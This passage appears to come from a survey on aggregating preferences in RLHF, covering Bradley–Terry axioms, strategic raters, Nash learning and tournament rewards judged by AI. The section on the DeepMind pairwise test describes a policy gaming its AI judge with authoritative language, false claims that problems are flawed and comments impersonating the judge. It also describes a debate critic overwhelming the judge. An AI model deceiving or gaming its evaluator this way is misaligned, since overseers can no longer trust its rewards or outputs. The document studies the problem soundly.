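If raters have different values, there may be no true score for a fit to recover. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, therefore judge methods by axioms, or properties that any reasonable method should have. They focus on two:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the method ranks it higher.
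- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, the method returns it.

They prove that Bradley–Terry fits can fail both tests when the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an answer's features. In the following example, the features are length and accuracy.

| Answer | Words | Accuracy out of 100 | Fitted score |
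|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 100 | 0.477 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 0.340 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 95 | 1 | −0.005 |

Suppose 60% of raters care mostly about accuracy and slightly prefer longer answers, so they rank the answers A, B, D, C. The other 40% want short answers and rank them D, C, B, A. Everyone prefers D to C, the first group because D is more accurate and the second because it is shorter. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted score adds 0.0014 points per word and 0.0020 per mark of accuracy. D has one more mark than C but five fewer words, so it gains 0.0020, loses 0.0069 and scores below C. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates majority consistency, because a linear score with a higher weight on accuracy would produce the majority's ranking.

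The unanimous vote has little effect because C and D are so similar that changing the weights barely changes the gap between them. Changing the weights greatly changes the gaps between A or B and C or D, so the fit sets the weights mostly from the comparisons on which raters are split.

Ge and colleagues' proof covers every convex loss that rewards agreement with the raters. This includes R3M's capped loss, so limiting the influence of upsets doesn't solve the problem. If each answer has its own unrestricted score, Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality. Reward models fall between these two cases because they usually compute a linear score from features that the network also learns. The theorem doesn't show how often reward models violate either axiom.

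One repair is to replace each pair's votes with the majority's choice before fitting. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantees majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. When no linear score can match the majority on every pair, the method has to reverse at least one pair. It may reverse a unanimous one, because it no longer distinguishes a 100% vote from a 51% vote.

Their solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds a ranking one place at a time. It first requires every unanimous preference to hold. It then counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority, and gives first place to the answer with the highest count among those a linear score can rank first. It fills the remaining places in the same way. In the example, A beats three answers, B two, D one and C none, so the result is A, B, D, C.

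This rule satisfies both axioms, but it requires the majority's choice on every pair, and most reward-model data has only one comparison per answer. It also ranks answers without giving the meaningful gaps between them that policy-gradient training needs. Majority consistency is also open to dispute. In the Pell Grant example, it requires the reward model to favour leaving the grant out.

### Near-copies of an answer

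Even when the raters stay the same, duplicate answers can change which preferences win. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three groups of raters, in which A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks it first. Adding a copy of C puts B first, because B does better against C than A does. Adding such a copy to a leaderboard would be strategic nomination. In training data, duplicates can appear by accident, because language models often write similar answers to the same prompt.

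| Data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.12 | – |
| Copy of C added | 0.04 | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Copy added, weighted by similarity | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Their method weights each answer by how different it is from the others. It represents answers as points in a space, usually with embeddings, and sets an answer's weight to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of the two answers in it. If A, B and C each have a third of the space and C is then duplicated, C and its copy get a sixth each, so together they count as much as C did alone.

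Exact copies are easy to merge without this method, but merging near-copies requires someone to decide how similar two answers must be. The weights avoid the need for a cut-off. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the effect of adding a new answer on the scores shrinks towards zero as that answer approaches an existing one. The proof assumes that the win rates in the data are accurate and that raters value similar answers about equally.

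They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and simulate three kinds of rater. With the ordinary fit, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average score, but adding near-copies moved those focused on art into first place. The average scores barely changed with the weighted fit. They chose this single prompt and its simulated raters to show the problem, so the test gives little evidence of how often near-copies matter in practice.

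The weights are reliable only if the similarity measure is. Adding the word "not" can make a correct answer false while hardly changing its embedding, so the method would treat the two versions as near-copies. An unusual answer can get a large weight because it has no close neighbours. A manipulator who knows the measure could therefore submit answers that have far-apart embeddings but the same strengths and weaknesses.

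### Raters who misreport

Raters with different values may also have a reason to lie. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that estimate a separate set of weights for each rater and then choose the policy with the highest average value. Their simplest example has two raters and two answers. Suppose the first rater cares only about humour and the second only about detail. Answer A has ½ unit of each, while B has ¾ unit of humour and no detail.

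| First rater's report | Estimated average for A | Estimated average for B | Chosen answer | True value to first rater | True value to second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.375 | A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claims to dislike detail | 0.25 | 0.375 | B | 0.75 | 0 |

The rater lies by choosing the less detailed answer in comparisons where they don't care about detail. These choices are consistent with each other, so they look like an honest preference.

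In the worst case, one liar among many raters can destroy almost all of the policy's value. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case where the other raters have mild preferences and the liar claims a very strong preference for a feature that nobody values. The other raters lose nearly all the value they would have received, even though the liar gains almost nothing. This can happen because the method lets one person claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. In an ordinary pooled fit, a rater's influence depends more on how many comparisons they make.

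A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k raters can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average value. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. By this theorem, when there are three or more possible winners, the only strategyproof way to pick one without using chance is to let a single voter decide. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Letting one rater decide gives an average value of about 0.1, while the shared second choice gives 0.99.

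They avoid this limit by assuming that a policy can adjust each feature independently, for instance by adding humour without removing detail. Their method estimates each rater's weights and takes the median weight for each feature. The policy then maximises features with a positive median and minimises those with a negative one. A rater who wants more detail gains nothing from exaggerating, because raising a weight that is already positive cannot change the sign of the median. Claiming to dislike detail could only make the outcome worse for that rater.

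This makes honesty the best strategy if the weights are known exactly. With estimated weights, a rater may still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. The method also uses the least favourable weights consistent with the data. Its accuracy guarantee includes an error term proportional to k√(d/n), for k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater. With ten times as many raters, each must make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep this term constant.

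The median also ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant is worth −1 to four users in five and +10 to the fifth. The average is +1.2, but the median is −1, so the rule leaves the grant out. This gap of 2.2 would remain however many users took part. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, but that is true only when preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. Using the average would help the low-income students but would also reward anyone who falsely claimed a +10.

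### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds of the group prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Every answer wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score.

Small changes in the raters then have large effects. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of the raters, A has the highest score, and a policy trained without a penalty would learn to write only A. If one rater in a hundred moves from the first group to the second, B has the highest score and the policy would learn to write only B.

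*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts the chance that a rater prefers the first. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't give each answer a separate score. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. In the cycle, a policy that always writes A loses two times in three to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent. When the raters' shares change as above, the best mixture moves only from 34% A, 32% B and 34% C to 34% A, 34% B and 32% C.

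Adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't distort the equilibrium, because the copy and the original split the original's probability. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, the best mixture is about 42% A, 15% B and 42% C, and adding copies of C leaves the shares of A and B unchanged.

To find this policy, Munos and colleagues train a policy against an opponent. At each step, the current policy and the opponent each write an answer to the same prompt, and the policy's reward is the predicted chance that its answer wins. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one. Many earlier methods for such games converge only in the average of all past policies, which would require storing many copies of a large language model. Nash-MD doesn't need this averaging, and they prove that it converges when the policy has a separate adjustable probability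 for every answer. They tested neural-network versions on text summarisation.

Later work simplified the choice of opponent. Munos and colleagues note that the online IPO method approximates the equilibrium by having the policy compete against itself. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Ye and colleagues extended the theory to learning from a fixed set of comparisons.

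This approach takes more computation than using a reward model. Each answer must be compared with an opponent's, and comparing 16 answers with each other takes 120 predictions instead of 16 scores. Developers also have no score to use as a threshold when filtering data. The equilibrium may be a random mixture, so two people who ask the same question can get answers that favour different groups. Munos and colleagues think this reflects diverse preferences better, but such random variation would be hard to defend for a question about medical treatment.

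### The case for a single score

A single score can rank answers correctly even when raters disagree widely. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average value if disagreement about each answer is independent and follows the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. For example, suppose two answers have average values of 1 and 0, and personal taste adds an independent, normally distributed amount to each with a standard deviation of 2. About 64% of raters prefer the answer with the higher average. The proof doesn't cover the Pell Grant example, where users disagree far more about one answer than the other.

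Ignoring the strength of preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit ranks answers as if it replaced each rater's value for an answer with its percentile among all the answers. A rater who already ranks an answer first can't raise its score by caring about it more. This hurts low-income students in the example, but it stops a small group with extreme views from controlling the result. The researchers warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

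Cycles may also be rare. Munos and colleagues acknowledge a long debate about whether individuals have cyclic preferences, though groups can have them even when no individual does. Developers can check for cycles if they collect enough comparisons of the same answers.

The alternatives don't solve the Pell Grant problem either. With only those two answers, the Nash equilibrium always picks the one that leaves out the grant, because 80% of users prefer it. A single score would work if the reward model also took the user's income as an input, since it could then rank the answer with the grant first for the students who need it.

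## Tournaments between answers as a training reward

Nash training compares each answer with one from an opponent policy. A simpler option is to compare the policy's own answers with each other, since many training methods already generate several for each prompt. In 2026, several teams had an AI judge make these comparisons and used the resulting scores as rewards, without training a reward model first.

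Their methods use group-relative training, a policy-gradient method in which the policy generates a group of answers to one prompt. How much training raises or lowers the probability of each answer depends on the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### Groups with identical rewards

For a maths problem, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. If all eight answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Developers often discard such groups and generate new ones. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project of Mistral AI and the University of Cambridge, sends these uniform groups to an AI judge instead. Groups with both right and wrong answers keep the program's rewards.

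In the experiments, between 43% and 47% of groups went to the judge. Early in training, most of these groups contained only wrong answers, but groups with only correct answers became more common as the policy improved.

The main judge was DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the policy. It read the problem, the correct final answer and two of the policy's written solutions, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The first solution's outcome o is γ for a win, ½ for a tie and 1 − γ for a loss, where γ lies between ½ and 1. With γ below 1, a win counts as less than certain evidence that the solution is better. If γ = 0.9 and two solutions were compared only with each other, their scores in a Bradley–Terry fit would differ by at most log 9, or about 2.2, even if one won every time.

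In the full tournament, every solution meets the other seven, which takes 28 judgements. Each solution's reward is its average outcome.

### Three opponents instead of seven

The cheaper version starts before the group is complete. As each new solution arrives, the judge compares it with the best, the worst and the median of those already there. The second solution has only one possible opponent and the third has two, while the remaining five have three each:

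1 + 2 + (5 × 3) = 18 judgements

For a group of 16, the same rule would need 42 judgements instead of 120.

Average outcomes would be misleading because solutions are compared with different opponents. A solution that stays at the top is compared with every new solution, including the weak ones, while the last one added is compared with only three others. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model, counting each outcome o as a fraction of a win. They penalize large scores because each solution has few results, then rescale the scores so that the best solution gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

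### What rescaling does to a near tie

Suppose the judge declares a tie in 27 of the 28 comparisons and prefers A to B in the other one. There is then only slight evidence that A is better. The next table uses average outcomes and γ = 0.9 to compare this group with one in which the judge consistently ranks the solutions from first to eighth.

| Group | Best and worst average outcome | After rescaling | Advantage of best and worst |
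|---|---|---|---|
| 28 ties | 0.50 and 0.50 | No difference | 0 and 0 |
| 27 ties, one win | 0.56 and 0.44 | 1 and 0 | +2.00 and −2.00 |
| Clear order | 0.90 and 0.10 | 1 and 0 | +1.53 and −1.53 |

A single verdict raises A's advantage from zero to more than the clear winner's in the last row. The other six solutions in the nearly tied group have an advantage of zero, so the group influences training less than a clearly ordered one does. But if that verdict was a mistake, training uses A's full advantage to make the wrong solution more likely.

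Soft outcomes make the scores more cautious, but group-relative training removes that caution before it reaches the policy, mainly by dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation. This division gives the same advantages with or without rescaling to 0–1. It also cancels γ in the full tournament, since a smaller γ shrinks every difference by the same proportion. Dividing by a fixed number instead of each group's own spread would be one way to keep the caution.

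### What the judge added

Zhou and colleagues tested the trained policies on four sets of competition mathematics problems, one set of graduate science questions and one set of programming problems. The table gives the average score across all six.

| Reward | Average score | Judgements per judged group |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards only | 46.3 | 0 |
| Individual marks for every group | 47.3 | 8 |
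| Individual marks for tied groups only | 51.3 | 8 |
| Full tournament for every group | 51.6 | 28 |
| Full tournament for tied groups only | 53.5 | 28 |
| Three-opponent tournament for tied groups only | 53.9 | At most 18 |

Most of the improvement came from using groups that would otherwise have been wasted. Individual marks on those groups added 5.0 points to the verifiable-reward score, and replacing the marks with a full tournament added another 2.2. The marks were at a disadvantage because the judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1 and was instructed to reserve 0 for incorrect solutions, so a group of eight wrong solutions could easily tie again. A finer scale might have narrowed the 2.2-point gap.

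The reduced tournament scored 0.4 points higher than the full one, but without error bars that lead is too small to mean much. The full version did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 66.7 to 63.5, and the reduced version did better on the 2026 AIME, 59.0 to 54.6.

Both tournaments cut the number of solutions the policy had to generate for each training step from 908 to about 460. Steps took 27% to 41% less time, but this required extra hardware to run the judge.

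When every solution is wrong, the judge's ranking determines which kind of failure is rewarded. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the correct answer was 27. One solution guessed 41 with almost no reasoning, while another inferred a false pattern from small cases and answered 20. The judge preferred the second because it showed some reasoning and was numerically closer. This preference encourages the good habit of trying small cases, but it also teaches the policy to present an unproved pattern as a solution.

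### Position bias

AI judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in their instructions. Zhou and colleagues randomise the order of each pair, which turns this bias into noise. The noise averages out over many comparisons but not within one group, where a solution with three comparisons has a one-in-four chance of appearing in the same position every time.

They also enter every result twice, once as i against j and once as j against i, with the outcome reversed. This duplication cannot remove position bias, because both entries add the same term to the loss. It only doubles the weight of the results relative to the penalty.

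Judging each pair in both orders is more effective. Suppose a judge scores two equally good answers 8 and 7 because it adds a point to whichever comes first. Reversing the order gives 7 and 8, so both answers total 15. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, which doubles the number of judgements. Arena instead adds a position term to the fit, which needs fewer judgements, but estimating the term reliably would require pooling results from many groups.

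### Choosing a tournament format

ArenaRL, from Alibaba, trains language models to plan trips and write research reports, tasks with no single correct answer to check. The researchers found that individual marks tended to bunch together, such as between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 1. Repeated marks for the same answer varied about as much as marks for different answers. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation then magnifies this noise.

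ArenaRL replaces marks with ranks. In a group of N answers, the best gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. This keeps the rewards from bunching together, but if the judge can't distinguish the answers, a random order produces advantages just as large as a correct one. Ranks help only if the judge is more reliable when it compares answers than when it marks them separately.

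The team tried five formats with groups of eight. The last column gives the trained policy's average win rate against reference answers on five kinds of travel task. The rate was 16.4% before reinforcement learning.

| Format | How it works | Pairs compared | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Every answer meets one reference answer from the same policy | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | Answers with similar records meet over three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
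| Double elimination | An answer leaves after two defeats; the first draw is random | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Anchor results set the draw, then one defeat eliminates | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | Every answer meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded format came within half a point of the round robin while using half as many comparisons. Seeding keeps the strongest answers apart in the early rounds, so a good answer is less likely to be eliminated early by a better one. The anchor is the answer the policy writes when it always picks the most probable next token. Because the judge reads each pair in both orders, the seeded format still takes 28 judgements for eight answers.

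With groups of 16, ArenaRL's win rate on travel tasks rose to 41.8%, compared with 16.4% and 17.2% for two methods that scored each answer individually. On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and the other two methods won 25.2% each. These rates cover only valid reports, and one of the other methods produced 17 from 100 prompts, while ArenaRL produced 99.

These gaps make the evidence for tournaments look stronger than it is. ArenaRL's judge was given the policy's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for the rival methods was given only the final answers, so the experiment varied both the reward method and what the judge saw. Qwen3-Max was also both the training judge and one of the two judges in the final test, which could favour a policy that had learned to produce answers it rates highly. As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues compared the AI judges' verdicts with people's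 and found 73.9% agreement.

An earlier method, Pref-GRPO, trained image generators with a full round robin, using each image's win rate as its reward. Its developers claim that this reduces reward hacking, another name for gaming. Zhang and colleagues describe its results only as promising. In principle, win rates limit the effect of one wildly overrated image. If a scorer gives one image in a group of eight an enormous score, that image's advantage approaches 2.65, while the other seven all get about −0.38, regardless of quality. With win rates and a clear order, the overrated image's advantage is 1.53 and the others keep their order, but the overrated image still gets the highest reward.

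### Repeated knockouts

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains policies to write research reports, but it shuffles the reports and repeats the knockout instead of seeding it. A knockout among eight reports takes seven judgements, and each win earns a point. The method adds up each report's points over several tournaments and rescales the totals to 0–1.

In a single unseeded knockout, the second-best report has a 1 in 7 chance of meeting the best in the first round and scoring nothing. With three independent draws, the chance of this happening in all three is 1 in 343. Repeating the tournament can also cancel out the judge's random errors, but not its consistent preferences.

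In another version, the judge reads four reports at once and chooses two to advance. Each tournament then needs only three judgements, although each involves more reading. The table shows scores on a test of research reports after 1,100 training steps.

| Tournaments per group | Two reports at a time | Four reports at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.20 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 52.96 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 47.81 | 46.04 |
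| 4 | 55.04 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 53.84 | 55.09 |

The best alternatives were GDPO, a method using individual marks, at 50.71, and a round robin at 50.57. The best tournament setting led both by more than 4 points. But in both versions, repeating the knockout three times gave worse results than repeating it twice, for no obvious reason. Each number comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the variation. The ten tournament settings average 51.8, only about 1 point above GDPO, so part of the 4-point lead probably comes from picking the best of ten results.

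To test whether the policies had merely learned the training judge's preferences, Yang and colleagues had a different language model score the reports from step 600. All four tournament settings still beat every alternative, scoring from 38.64 to 43.06 against 35.50 for the round robin. But the highest-scoring setting changed from three tournaments per group under the training judge to four under the new one.

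The comparison also gave every method the same number of training steps, though some methods took much longer to complete them. Reaching step 600 took about 68 hours with three knockouts, 89 hours with a round robin and 11 hours with individual marks.

### Opponents from outside the group

*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's answers with those of other language models instead of with each other. Before training, the researchers collect answers from three opponents. During training, each of the policy's answers to a prompt is compared with the same opponent's answer and earns 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. An answer more than 300 words longer than its opponent's automatically gets 0, which limits the benefit of padding.

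An Elo rating determines the choice of opponent. The probability of choosing an opponent is proportional to

e^(−gap / T)

where gap is the difference between the two ratings and T controls how strongly the method favours close matches. The policy starts at 1350 and the opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With T = 200, the initial probabilities are about 79%, 18% and 4%. As the policy's rating rises, it meets the stronger opponents more often.

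The next table gives results after 500 steps on two tests with AI judges, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.35% | 33.59% | 7.84 |
| Individual scores | 49.01% | 37.41% | 7.79 |
| One fixed opponent (Qwen2.5-32B) | 51.18% | 35.55% | 7.89 |
| Opponents chosen by Elo rating | 51.18% | 38.03% | 7.82 |

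After adjustment for length, the Elo method beat individual scores by only 0.6 points. The individual scores came from a different reward model, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of using comparisons.

The rating could be misleading. With T = 20, the policy faced its closest rival almost every time. It ended with the highest rating of any setting, 2400, although its AlpacaEval win rate had fallen from 50.8% to 43.6% by step 900. Zhao and colleagues blame a decline in the opponent, but its answers came from a fixed collection and could not have got worse. More likely, the policy had specialised in beating one opponent in front of one judge.

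Zhao and colleagues also report that comparisons are 4.5 times less noisy than individual marks, based on experts' ratings of creative writing. Their judge's marks explained only 0.3% of the variation in the experts' ratings, and it chose the better of two pieces only 55% to 64% of the time. When the experts' ratings differed by four points, which should have made the choice easiest, it was right 56% of the time. This shows that comparisons can retain a little information when marks contain almost none, but it doesn't support a general ratio of 4.5.

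### Pairwise rewards that made gaming faster

A preliminary experiment at Google DeepMind produced the opposite of what these methods are meant to achieve. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on problems similar to those in AIME, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as rewards. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model than the policy. It did not see the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the policy's true accuracy.

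In their standard method, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of eight independent votes that called the answer correct. Accuracy rose to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that impersonated the judge. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

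In the pairwise version, the judge chose the better of two solutions from the policy, and the chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other 0. Kenton and colleagues hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one, but the policy gamed the pairwise reward faster than the standard one. They concluded that comparisons trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences but did not help the judge recognise correct solutions.

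The test was limited because the researchers trained on all the problems, leaving none for validation, and did not study the resulting solutions in detail. They did compare it with a standard run on the same data, using seven votes instead of eight to match the total number of judgements. The design was also simpler than a tournament because it turned each verdict directly into a reward, without fitting scores.

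A plausible explanation is that pairwise judging still gives a training signal once every solution in a group convinces the judge. Individual verdicts then all give a reward of 1, so the advantages in group-relative training fall to zero. A pairwise judge still has to pick a winner, so the policy keeps learning which wrong solution is more persuasive. Reasoning Arena used the same property to learn from groups that would otherwise have been wasted, but the property also keeps training going when the judge rewards better deception instead of better reasoning.

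Debate worked better in the DeepMind experiments. A second copy of the policy criticised each solution before the judge decided, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near that level for much longer. But in early tests without a word limit, the critic learned to overwhelm the judge with long criticisms and won on almost every problem.

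### What a tournament cannot see

Suppose all eight research reports in a group cite an invented source. The judge may detect this every time, but it still has to choose between reports with the same fault, so it picks the winner based on other qualities. The best report gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely, along with its invented source, while making the worst report less likely. On average, the tournament neither encourages nor discourages the fault.

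Individual marks have the same problem, because training subtracts the group's average, which cancels any deduction shared by every report. But developers can still see that the average mark is low. With ranks, the average reward is ½ in every group, regardless of how good the reports are.

Rewards from a tournament cannot show whether the policy is improving. Yang and colleagues warn that their reward curve isn't a reliable sign of when training has converged, because the reports being compared keep changing, so they measure progress with a separate test.

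A fixed outside opponent, as in Elo-Evolve, partly solves this. If the opponent's reports cite real sources, developers can notice the problem from the policy's low win rate. But if all eight reports lose, their advantages are still zero, so training can correct the fault only if at least one report avoids it and wins.

Another problem is that the policy may write almost the same answer several times. If six of the eight answers are nearly identical, the reward for a different answer depends mostly on how it does against those six. Copies of a model can change a leaderboard in a similar way.

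### Why the results conflict

| Method | Task | Judge | Pairwise reward against individual marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Arena | Maths | Much larger than the policy; sees the correct answer | 53.5 against 51.3 |
| ArenaRL | Travel plans | Stronger than the policy; no correct answer exists | 41.8% against 16.4% and 17.2% |
| Tournament-GRPO | Research reports | 72 billion parameters against 7 billion; no correct answer exists | 55.1 against 50.7 |
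| Elo-Evolve | General instructions | 14 billion parameters against 7 billion | 38.0% against 37.4%, adjusted for length |
| DeepMind's pairwise test | Maths | Weaker than the policy; does not see the correct answer | Gamed faster |

The difference in what the judges had to decide explains the conflict better than the subject of the task, which is competition mathematics in both the first and last rows. Reasoning Arena's judge saw only groups in which all the final answers were right or all were wrong, and was told which, so it never had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. DeepMind's judge often had to make that choice without help, so a persuasive wrong solution could beat a correct one.

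The judge's strength probably matters too. In all four favourable studies, the judge was larger or more capable than the policy. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, the policy gamed the standard reward faster. They did not repeat the pairwise test with judges of different strengths, which would have provided the most direct evidence.

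Differences in measurement may also explain some of the conflict. ArenaRL, Tournament-GRPO and Elo-Evolve relied mainly on AI judges to evaluate the trained policies. If a policy had learned a trick that appeals to AI judges in general, its measured quality would have risen along with its reward. Tournament-GRPO used a new judge for evaluation, which reduces this concern, but both of its judges came from the Qwen family. Only the two mathematics projects could compare the rewards with answers known to be correct.

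The effect of training length is harder to assess. Reasoning Arena trained for 1,500 steps without an obvious collapse, so it did not succeed just because training stopped early. In the DeepMind experiments, even the standard reward improved accuracy before reducing it, so a shorter run would have looked like a success. The same could be true of Elo-Evolve's 500-step results, given the later collapse with T = 20.

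The judge's ability to recognise correct work is therefore the most likely explanation, though these studies also differed in their policies, training algorithms and rewards. A cleaner test would be to train one policy on problems with known answers, hide those answers from the judge, and vary only the judge's strength and whether it marks or compares the policy's answers.
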